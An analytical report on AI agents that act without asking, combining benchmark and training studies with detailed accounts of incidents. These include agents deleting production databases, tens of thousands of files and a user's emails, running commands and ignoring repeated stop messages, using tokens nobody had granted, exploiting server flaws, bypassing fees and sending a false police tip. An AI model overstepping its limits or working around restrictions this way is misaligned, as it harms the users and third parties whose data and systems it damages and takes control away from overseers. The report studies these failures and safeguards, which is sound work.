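This is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave a long job running, since much of the benefit of being available may come in the first few minutes. But the agent needs to look around before it asks. When Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task description. The agents in SWE-Clar could also inspect the files before they asked. If an agent is asked to clean up old branches, the natural time for a question is after it has listed the branches and before it deletes any. Some gaps will still appear only after the user has left, when a command fails or a file contains something unexpected.

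### How often agents ask

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for clarification without being told to, and its evidence includes damage. The study used 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, and worded each one 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The wordings varied how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target and how far a mistake could spread, while the files and services stayed the same. The agents ran in containers with permission prompts switched off. A program compared the state before and after each run and recorded an "overstep" if the agent had touched the wrong object or done more than the task required. Nobody replied to questions, so a run ended if the agent asked one.

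| Harness and model | Asked | Acted safely | Overstepped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent declined, or stopped with a plan or dry run without asking a question. The abstract reports overstepping in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%, which is still high for instructions with no malicious intent.

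How often an agent asks depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku asked often in both harnesses, which fits Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked. The harness also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in question tool explains the difference.

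In the same two rows, however, Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 32% of runs in both harnesses. It acted less often in Codex, but nearly all of the actions it skipped would have been correct. Claude Haiku's overstep rate also barely changed between harnesses. The harnesses differ in other ways, so other factors may explain these results. Still, they suggest that making it easier to ask can add questions where the agent would have been careful anyway, without reducing its confident mistakes. If a user were available, some of those extra questions would lead to finished work, but the user couldn't prevent an overstep that the agent never asked about.

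The results depended most on how clearly the instruction identified the target. When it identified one object uniquely, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates, 8.6% were safe and 75.1% affected the wrong object. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because "which of these?" is an easy question to form. Vagueness about the action had a weaker effect on the results, and agents asked less often at the vaguest level than at the level before it.

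The agents responded to gaps in the instruction but hardly at all to the damage a wrong guess could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording described a contained setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. An agent that weighed possible harm as in Horvitz's model would ask at much lower levels of doubt when a mistake could do serious damage. The test used small models and changed only the wording, so stronger agents may do better.

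Even an agent that recognises its uncertainty may not act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often failed at an earlier stage. GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the gaps in the database tasks, and usually carried on with a wrong belief.

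### Why agents guess, and from what

When an agent fills a gap, it usually picks a plausible option that is readily available. In the operations tasks, agents chose an object from the surrounding files and records that seemed to match the description. In the database tasks, they chose a wrong column or definition with a promising name. In software repair, they followed common engineering practice, which is often right in general but wrong for the specific project. An earlier approval can also fill the gap, as when Claude Code's classifier treated permission for one action as covering a later, similar one.

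*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a Python script to read a CSV file (a plain-text table) and calculate the average, but didn't specify which column. Before training, the model wrote a script that always averaged the first column. The script would run without an error and print a number, so the user might not notice for some time that it had averaged the wrong column. After training, the same model wrote a script that let the user choose the column by name, which removed the need to ask.

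Developers usually train and test agents in ways that reward guesses like this. As Trinh and colleagues point out, the standard coding benchmarks provide complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets the same score as one that checked. Suppose nobody is present to reply during training, a working result earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0. If a guess is right with probability q, guessing earns q on average and stopping to ask earns nothing, so guessing is better however small q is. If a wrong guess instead lost k points, guessing would earn q − (1 − q)k on average, and stopping would be better whenever q was below k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 9 points, the agent should guess only if it is at least 90% sure.

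This explanation is plausible, but Trinh and colleagues argue for it more than they test it. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a user who replies and one without, and compare how often each asks questions. The evidence so far is indirect, showing that models ask better questions once training rewards them for it.

Agents' instructions differ on whether to ask for clarification. The system prompt in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous coding problems, tells the agent to ask when something is unclear rather than guess what the user wants. Claude Code's auto mode encourages the agent to carry on without clarifying questions. SWE-Clar uses both approaches in turn. During the conversation with the client, the prompt tells the agent to ask about missing details and warns that existing code's behavior does not prove what the client wants. Once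 the client has gone, it tells the agent to choose a reasonable implementation for anything still unspecified. That advice is sensible for writing new software, which the user can inspect and change, but much worse for deleting things.

### Training agents to ask

CLEAT trains a model to ask only when the answer is likely to improve the result. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user, but it wouldn't help to choose between the flights. Asking when they need to arrive would. The method defines the value of a question z at a point h in the conversation as

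g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the expected result if the agent asks the question and then continues, and V is the expected result if it continues by itself. Any questions that the agent would have asked anyway are already part of V, so g measures only what this question adds.

To estimate g, the researchers run the agent several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. In a typical group of five runs, the agent continues without the extra question in two, asks the most promising question in two, and asks a different question in one. Each question's estimated value is the average result of the runs that ask it minus the average result of the runs without the extra question. The researchers use these estimates to train a small second model, the controller, to predict which questions are worth asking. They use the same runs to train the agent to use the answers. For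 a new request, the controller asks the user a question only if it predicts a positive gain.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On IN3, a set of general instructions, some vague and some complete, the trained system asked about 85.6% of the vague ones. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so accuracy across all the instructions matters too. The trained system correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of them, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model and 77.47% for the best alternative method. It had therefore learned to tell vague requests from complete ones fairly well, though it still went ahead without asking on about one vague instruction in seven.

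IN3 does not test coding agents with access to someone's files, and simulated users answered the questions. The training method rewards success at the task, minus any penalty the benchmark sets for asking. If training penalizes a wrong deletion no more than any other failed task, it gives the agent no reason to become more careful as the possible damage grows. The method could include a larger penalty for more damaging mistakes, but the designer of the training tasks would have to add it.

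Two other training experiments gave good results. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a small reward for each question about missing information and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant question. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software repair. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for their bug-fixing agent. The agent's success rate was 36.8% with this model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's. The trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. When they removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% with no questions.

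### Overreach while a developer is taking part

Benchmarks use simulated users, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed nearly half of these candidates because the conversation did not support them. The study's percentages are shares of the remaining 16,118 episodes, not of the sessions.

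In 10.2% of these episodes (about 1,640), the agent went beyond the request on its own initiative. The researchers traced 67% of those (about 1,100) to scope overreach, in which the agent itself expanded the task. Sometimes it took a question or a request for an explanation as permission to edit the code. Other times it treated a narrow task as a reason to add infrastructure the developer had not requested.

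Developers took part in all of these sessions, so an agent can overreach even when a developer is involved. They may not have been watching when it happened, since a developer could start a task, step away and object on returning. The study also cannot show whether overreach is more common when people are away, because it includes only episodes that someone complained about and would miss, for example, a file that disappeared without anyone noticing.

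Vague instructions cause a smaller share of the problems than one might expect from the benchmarks. Tang and colleagues traced 15.4% of all episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36.5% to a failure to follow a clear one, and could not determine the cause in another 26.9%. These labels are fairly rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts on the cause in 72% of a sample. In the largest group of episodes, 38.3% of the total, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. A clarifying question would have added little in those cases, because the developer had already given the answer. Stopping the agent would have required a veto or an interruption.

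In most of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. The agent damaged the code, the project or something outside it in 1,372 cases, and in 11 of those the damage was hard to reverse. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, for instance by rewriting a repository's history and deleting uncommitted work. The low number of hard-to-reverse cases is some reassurance about attended use, but it may be due in large part to the developers, since the agent corrected itself without pushback in only 3% of the cases where the conversation shows how a problem ended. That 3% is partly a result of the method, which looks for pushback. In command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, 7.8% of the damaging episodes affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 1.6% in code editors.

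## Three reported deletions: DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and a 48,000-file project

The most detailed accounts of serious losses come from the owners themselves, three of whom wrote about theirs in 2026. In February, Claude Code deleted the live servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. In April, a Cursor agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a project on a Windows computer. Only the DataTalks.Club account makes clear that a person was following the run. That person read what the agent was about to do and let it go ahead.

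### DataTalks.Club

Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, gives the fullest of the three accounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. According to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. Terraform is a program that creates and removes cloud servers, databases and networks from a written description. It keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list, so it can be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in place.

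On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the infrastructure that ran the course platform. He rejected the advice because sharing the infrastructure would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. As a result, any Terraform mistake on the new site could also affect the course platform.

At about 10 p.m. he let Claude run the Terraform commands that plan and create resources. He saw a long list of new resources, even though most of the infrastructure already existed, so he stopped the agent and asked why. The state file was still on his old computer, and without it Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure. He cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

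He then told Claude to use the AWS command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. Claude reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the missing state file, and transferred the archive to the new machine. He pointed Claude to it to compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice.

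Next, Claude said it could not finish with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead. It explained that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This would probably have been right before the swap, when the state file would have listed only the duplicates. But the old file, now in place, included the live database, the network and the load balancers. Grigorev found the explanation logical and did not stop the command. He discovered the mistake when he checked the course site and it was down.

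The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1.9 million rows. It also deleted the automatic snapshots he was counting on as backups. AWS support found a snapshot that did not appear in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, while Tom's Hardware attributes it to improper supervision. Both explanations are incomplete. The missing state file caused the duplicates, but the live site was in danger only once the file was restored. Grigorev had also interrupted a faulty command about an hour earlier, because a list of resources contradicted something he knew. Before the deletion, he saw an explanation that was easy to follow and didn't look wrong, but it omitted the fact he needed to recognize the danger.

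Grigorev had approved the shared setup, the use of an agent to run Terraform and the deletion of the duplicates. He accepted `terraform destroy` as a way to delete them, but he never knowingly approved the deletion of the course platform. It is less clear whether he clicked "allow" on anything, because his account does not name Claude Code's permission mode. He can't have been using auto mode, which Anthropic released about a month later. He writes that he "didn't stop" the agent, which suggests that the command ran without a prompt, though he might have written the same if he had clicked "allow". Afterwards he turned off automatic execution and file writes, so some actions had probably been running without his approval.

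Normally, `terraform destroy` lists the resources it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", an option that skips this wait. He therefore lost a chance to review the resources before the deletion began, and a long list of resources had alerted him to a problem earlier.

A question would have helped only if it mentioned that the state file now included the course database. If Claude had only asked whether to run `terraform destroy`, the user would presumably have agreed, since he had just read the proposal and found it sensible. He would have refused if Claude had asked whether to delete the database too. But an agent that could ask about the database would already know that the command went beyond its instructions.

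Auto mode's later rule on tearing down cloud infrastructure might have stopped the command, since Grigorev had asked to remove only the new resources and `terraform destroy` applies to everything in the state file. But the classifier could not have read that file, so it could not have shown him what the command would delete. He might then have approved the command for the same reason he let it run.

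Grigorev considers the incident his own fault. In his new routine, the agent no longer executes commands, and he reviews every Terraform plan and runs every destructive action himself. He also made changes that protect the data when nobody is paying attention:

- The state file is now in shared cloud storage, so it can't go missing with an old laptop.
- Some backups are outside Terraform's control, and an automatic job restores one every night to check that it works.
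- Deletion protection is on in both Terraform and AWS. Someone with enough access can still switch it off from the command line, and that could include an agent.

### PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the company's loss in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026). He wrote that Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all volume-level backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company Railway. A volume is a unit of cloud storage that works much like a disk.

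A blog post on bubbles.town describes how the deletion happened. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the service, when it met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production volumes. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The backups were stored in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too.

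The dates in different accounts refer to different events. Crane's post appeared on Saturday 25 April 2026 and says the deletion happened the previous afternoon. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) also gives a Friday afternoon, so the deletion happened on 24 April. The 27 April date is for an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

The accounts also disagree about the data. The OECD's AI-written summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reports a 30-hour outage and says months of data were wiped out. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the data was "eventually recovered". The reports of lost data most likely describe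 the situation before the recovery. The Verge does not explain how the data was recovered, and it is unclear whether all of it was. The outage was still serious for PocketOS's customers. According to gu-log, some had relied on the software for five years and could not open their stores without it.

No clear public record shows whether anyone was watching the agent, or whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. People often do something else while an agent works, so the fact that it happened during normal working time, on a Friday afternoon, proves little. If Cursor did show a prompt, someone approved a request to delete a storage volume, a surprising step for fixing a credential problem in staging. If it did not, nobody had a realistic chance to interrupt, because the deletion took nine seconds.

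There is also no report that the agent expressed doubt before the deletion. According to *Cursor AI Deletes PocketOS Production Database in 9 Seconds*, when Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it acknowledged that it had broken an explicit rule never to guess and had neither checked the documentation nor confirmed which environment the deletion would affect.

The Verge warns readers to treat such details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot itself. The confession is weak evidence about what happened inside the model. When someone asks a model to explain an earlier action, it generates a new explanation from the conversation so far, and it can produce a convincing admission of carelessness even if it registered no uncertainty at the time. If the quoted rule is genuine, though, it shows the limits of telling an agent not to guess, since the rule can only work when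 the agent detects that it is guessing.

The database would very probably have survived if the agent had asked for clarification when the credentials failed, when it needed a token that nobody had given it, or when it was about to delete the volume.

A question about deleting a volume would have been much harder to misunderstand than one about using the domain token. The Verge reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this kind of access, so someone might have approved its use, thinking it could do little harm.

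Crane blames "systemic failures" at two vendors, apparently Cursor and Railway. Railway bears a considerable share of the responsibility. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion, however confident the agent was. Backups stored elsewhere would have let PocketOS restore its data much sooner. A confirmation step might have helped less than it seems, because a program that can send a delete request can often send the confirmation too, much as Terraform's auto-approve option gives approval in advance. Keeping deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them would be safer, because this works even if nobody is there and the agent has no doubts.

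PocketOS also contributed by leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the company allowed the agent to operate with production-level access. This is consistent with The Verge's report if the agent had this access but nobody had knowingly granted it.

### The 48,000 files

The evidence for the September deletion is weaker. The press reports are based on one developer's Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the deletion on 25 September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), gives the most technical detail and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

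The developer was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had clear instructions to copy the files it needed, make and test the repairs on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of the 11 repair jobs went well.

The last job was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which the developer called the mirror. Antipov writes that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. These led to the live project, and the agent's script followed them and deleted the files there.

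The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror it was meant to remove, and the developer identified the other 48,218 (87%) as live files. The run took 103 seconds. The script also destroyed most of the project's local version history. Git could still list thousands of file names, InternetUA reports, but it no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

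Claude then wrote to the developer: "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The script had already finished. The reports do not establish whether the developer was at the screen. The wording suggests someone was, but a person who came back an hour later would have seen the same message.

They also do not establish which approval setting was in use. By then auto mode was the default on several plans, so its classifier, rather than the developer, may have reviewed the script. The classifier might well have allowed it, because it would have had the script's text but no listing that showed where the folders led. Both the classifier and the agent could have mistaken this for the deletion of an old test copy, which the job required.

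An ordinary clarifying question would not have prevented the loss. If Claude had asked "should I delete the old mirror before I rebuild it?", the sensible answer would have been yes. If it had asked whether to leave the live files alone, the developer could only have repeated the original instruction. Claude needed to ask about the junctions, but it gave no sign of having recognised them as links.

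A person reading the script before it ran might have done better, particularly if they remembered that the mirror contained links. Otherwise, they would have seen a permission prompt with a reasonable-looking script for a task they had assigned. Someone could in principle have interrupted the script, since 103 seconds is much longer than nine, but it deleted about 540 files a second on average. At that rate, someone who noticed the problem and stopped the script within 20 seconds would still have lost nearly 11,000 files.

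A dry run, in which the script lists what it would delete without deleting anything, would have been more useful. The list would have been more than seven times as long as a list of the mirror's own files, and would probably have included paths that led through the links. Claude Code also has a sandbox that can limit which files a command reaches, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The sandbox would have helped only if its limits had blocked access to the live project.

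Reddit commenters mainly said that the developer should have kept a copy on a remote server such as GitHub. This would not have prevented the mistake, but it could have reduced it to an inconvenience.

### What an available person could have changed

| | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | 48,000 files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was a person at the keyboard? | Yes, when the agent announced the command | No clear record | No clear record |
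| Which approval setting was on? | No record, but not auto mode | No clear record | No clear record |
| Did the agent show doubt about what it would delete? | No, though it said its first method had failed | None reported | None reported |
| Would a question have prevented the loss? | Only one that mentioned the live database | Very probably | Only one about the linked folders |
| Main failure | Approval without the key fact | Unasked question | Unseen hazard |

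Of the three cases, DataTalks.Club comes closest to an approval given without reading. Grigorev read the agent's explanation but not the list of resources that the command would delete. PocketOS is the clearest case of an unasked question, because the agent apparently never tried to reach anyone. An available person could have saved the database only if Cursor had shown them the command or the agent had been more inclined to ask.

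None of the three owners gave an instruction as vague as "clean up old branches". Grigorev wanted only the duplicates deleted, and the Windows developer wanted the original files left alone. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, and no account mentions a request that could have covered live data. The agents acted on false beliefs about what the state file listed, what the volume contained and where the folders led. The PocketOS agent also went beyond its task by using a token that nobody had given it, so both of Anthropic's categories, overeagerness and an honest mistake about an action's reach, seem to apply in that case.

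An agent can often check facts like these without help. Grigorev's state file was on the machine, and Windows marks junctions differently from ordinary folders. If Horvitz's model includes checking as another option, a person's absence matters less, because checking takes the same effort at any hour.

Suppose that in the branch example checking a fact settles the matter and counts as a loss of 1, which is less than the loss from asking even when someone is there. An agent that puts the risk at one in a thousand expects to lose 10 if it deletes without checking, so it checks first, whether or not anyone is awake. An agent that sees practically no risk still has no reason to check, which is probably what happened with the 48,000 files. To address this, a harness could require a dry run before every bulk deletion, whatever the agent's estimate. For the branches, a dry run would show which copies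 the agent was about to delete, but only the user could say whether those were the ones they meant.

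## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and Anthropic's review of its own agent runs

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete, then watched on her phone as it deleted hundreds of emails. She could read its commands and send it messages, but she was too far from the computer to stop it in time. Anthropic had even less contact with some of its own agents. In July, one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and nobody at the company noticed for ten weeks.

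### An instruction that disappeared

Yue is Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before she gave it her real one. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what happened next. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent was therefore allowed to read the inbox but not to change anything without Yue's approval, even if she didn't reply. Her request made the agent's scope explicit, unlike "Clean up old branches".

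Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction generally works like this:

1. The model keeps no memory between calls. For each call, the harness sends it the session so far, including the user's instructions, the earlier tool calls and their results.
2. All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can receive at once. Every email the agent reads takes up some of that space.
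3. When the window is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the older part of the session.
4. The harness replaces the older part with the summary, usually keeps the latest messages word for word, and continues from there.
5. Anything missing from the summary is now missing from every later call, although the user can still scroll back to it in the chat.

A summary written to keep a job going will probably include the goal and the progress so far. A condition like Yue's is more easily lost, because nothing the agent has done yet depends on it. Without that condition, her request is only about which emails to archive or delete, and an agent could easily take it as permission to delete them. The run created this ambiguity, which wasn't in her original request. Yue had no reason to repeat the instruction because, as far as she knew, it still applied.

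Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each batch of 20 emails takes up 8,000. A test inbox of 100 emails would need only 40,000 tokens, so compaction would never happen. A real inbox would fill the window after 500 emails. Yue would have learned nothing from the test inbox about how the agent behaved after compaction, however many weeks it behaved well there.

Longer runs are riskier because a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. If each summary kept the condition 95% of the time, it would survive ten summaries only about 60% of the time.

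Yue's explanation is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and agents also break instructions they still have in full. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, violations of explicit constraints were the largest group of problems. A controlled comparison could separate the two causes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuild reported incidents in pairs that differ only in the reported cause. For this case, one version would leave the instruction out of the summary and the other would keep it.

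If Yue is right, the agent had little reason to ask her anything, because compaction had removed her instruction not to delete at once, the one sentence that would have made it hesitate. In Horvitz's model, its estimate of the risk had fallen sharply although nothing about the inbox had changed, so it would have made the same mistake even with Yue sitting beside the Mac mini that ran it.

A permission prompt for each deletion would have been safer, because the harness enforces it whatever the summary contains. Anthropic recommends deny rules in Claude Code for the same reason. A harness could also copy the user's restrictions word for word into the session after every compaction. The copied text would take little space, but something would have to identify which sentences are restrictions, and the model would still have to obey them.

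### Trying to stop an agent from a phone

Yue had her phone with her and was near enough to the Mac mini to run to it, though her account doesn't give her exact location. Willison describes a screenshot of the chat in which she asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone.

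She then ran to the computer and ended the process by hand, according to *When OpenClaw cleans your email inbox, and you cannot stop it*. About three minutes had passed between her first and last messages, and she doesn't say how long it took her to reach the computer. If she had been at the keyboard, she could probably have stopped the agent within seconds of noticing the problem.

Yue could see the commands on her phone, while many people have no such view when an agent works in the background. But a chat message can stop an agent only if the harness delivers it promptly and the model then acts on it. It is unclear whether the harness held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing or the model received them and carried on. Ending the process works in either case, so anyone supervising an agent remotely needs a stop control that acts directly on the harness and doesn't depend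 on the model's response.

Yue also spent the first minute on a question, which was reasonable because she had to work out what the agent was doing before she could object. People have to do this before most interruptions, and that is one reason watching an agent is a weaker protection than approving its actions in advance.

Press reports made the loss sound larger than it probably was. Gizmodo wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshot excluded recent mail and a list of messages to keep. They also moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them. Errors like this are common in coverage of agent incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name.

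### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes things Claude did on real websites and servers that the company's staff did not intend. Most of the cases came from a review of saved transcripts that began in July. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice target and is not supposed to have internet access. It then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allow this on purpose.

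The reviewers first looked for incidents as serious as those Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, and found none. They then searched for milder cases. Anthropic is still reviewing a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, its own everyday use of Claude, and the environments in which it trains Claude with internet access.

The report describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
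- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. As Rijo points out, the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs in which Claude behaved this way. Readers therefore cannot calculate how common the behaviour was, or how many of the runs had a user whom Claude could have asked.

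*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form and that the department processed none of them. The repeated filings suggest that nobody noticed the first in time to prevent the rest.

The September incidents were worse, because Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three companies during security tests. But people had told Claude to carry out attacks in those tests, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Some of the October cases are closer to ordinary use, because Claude was doing work such as data analysis when it met an obstacle.

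### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as forms of "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it used a flaw in the university's server to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found working credentials for a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it.

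In at least one case, the agent could have asked a person what to do. Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it came to a state agency's database that charged a fee, and it found a way to query the database without paying. The researcher could easily have told it whether to pay the fee or use other data, though it is unclear whether the researcher was at the screen at the time.

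If Claude had asked, the researcher could have chosen between legitimate options or told it to give up, but could not have authorised the workaround. A researcher cannot waive a state agency's fee, and only the university could allow Claude to run commands on its server. Yue, however, could have authorised the deletion of her own email. Most of the earlier examples in which an answer would have helped also concerned the user's own files or data, so the user could give permission.

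The absence of a user also doesn't fully explain Claude's behaviour, because an agent that can't get an answer in an automated test can still stop and report that it did not finish. Claude may have kept going because of the training incentives that Trinh and colleagues describe. Anthropic is modifying its training to make the behaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

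Other companies' models behave similarly. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. In their offline copy, five models from four companies used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. None did so in 30 control runs.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Nothing was blocking Claude in the report's best-known case, so the case is not an example of persistence. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

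On 18 July Claude reached a page about an unsolved homicide with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. The message asked the police to get in touch, but Claude left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic believes that Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The blank fields fit that view, but anyone reading the tip couldn't have known what Claude intended.

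In Anthropic's case, nobody had written down the crucial restriction, whereas Yue had stated hers and the agent lost it. Anthropic's model had to decide for itself whether a false police tip counted as "destructive". Any person asked to approve the submission would have refused. Anthropic had tried to answer such questions in advance, but its list did not cover this one. A rule against submitting any form would have covered it, but would also have excluded some harmless example tasks.

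In this case, the model could have left the form alone and lost almost nothing, because another random page would have served just as well. Suppose that skipping a page is a loss of 0.1 and sending something harmful is a loss of 100. By the rule from Horvitz's model, an agent working alone should skip the form once it puts the chance of harm above about 0.1%. Even slight doubt would have been enough reason to skip it without asking anyone. The model either had no such doubt or did not act on it.

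### Ten weeks before anyone noticed

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say Anthropic's notification came on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. By either date, the delay in detecting and reporting the incident was closer to three months than to the two the police mentioned when they called it "unacceptable".

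The police searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but they objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a killing. They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic believes that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knows, involved no customer data. The police tip does seem to have had little impact, but that was because it was labeled as spam, not because of any precaution Anthropic took. If the site had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time on it, and for ten weeks nobody at Anthropic would have known to tell them it was false. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure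 but argued that it showed the need for independent verification.

Late discovery can also let a mistake recur when the same setup runs many times. DataTalks.Club's founder learned of his loss when his site went down, and Yue watched hers happen, so both could act quickly to limit the damage. A false tip on someone else's website gives the person who started the run no such signal. Until Anthropic read the transcript, it had no reason to correct the instructions, and the agent could have made a similar mistake in any other run that used them.

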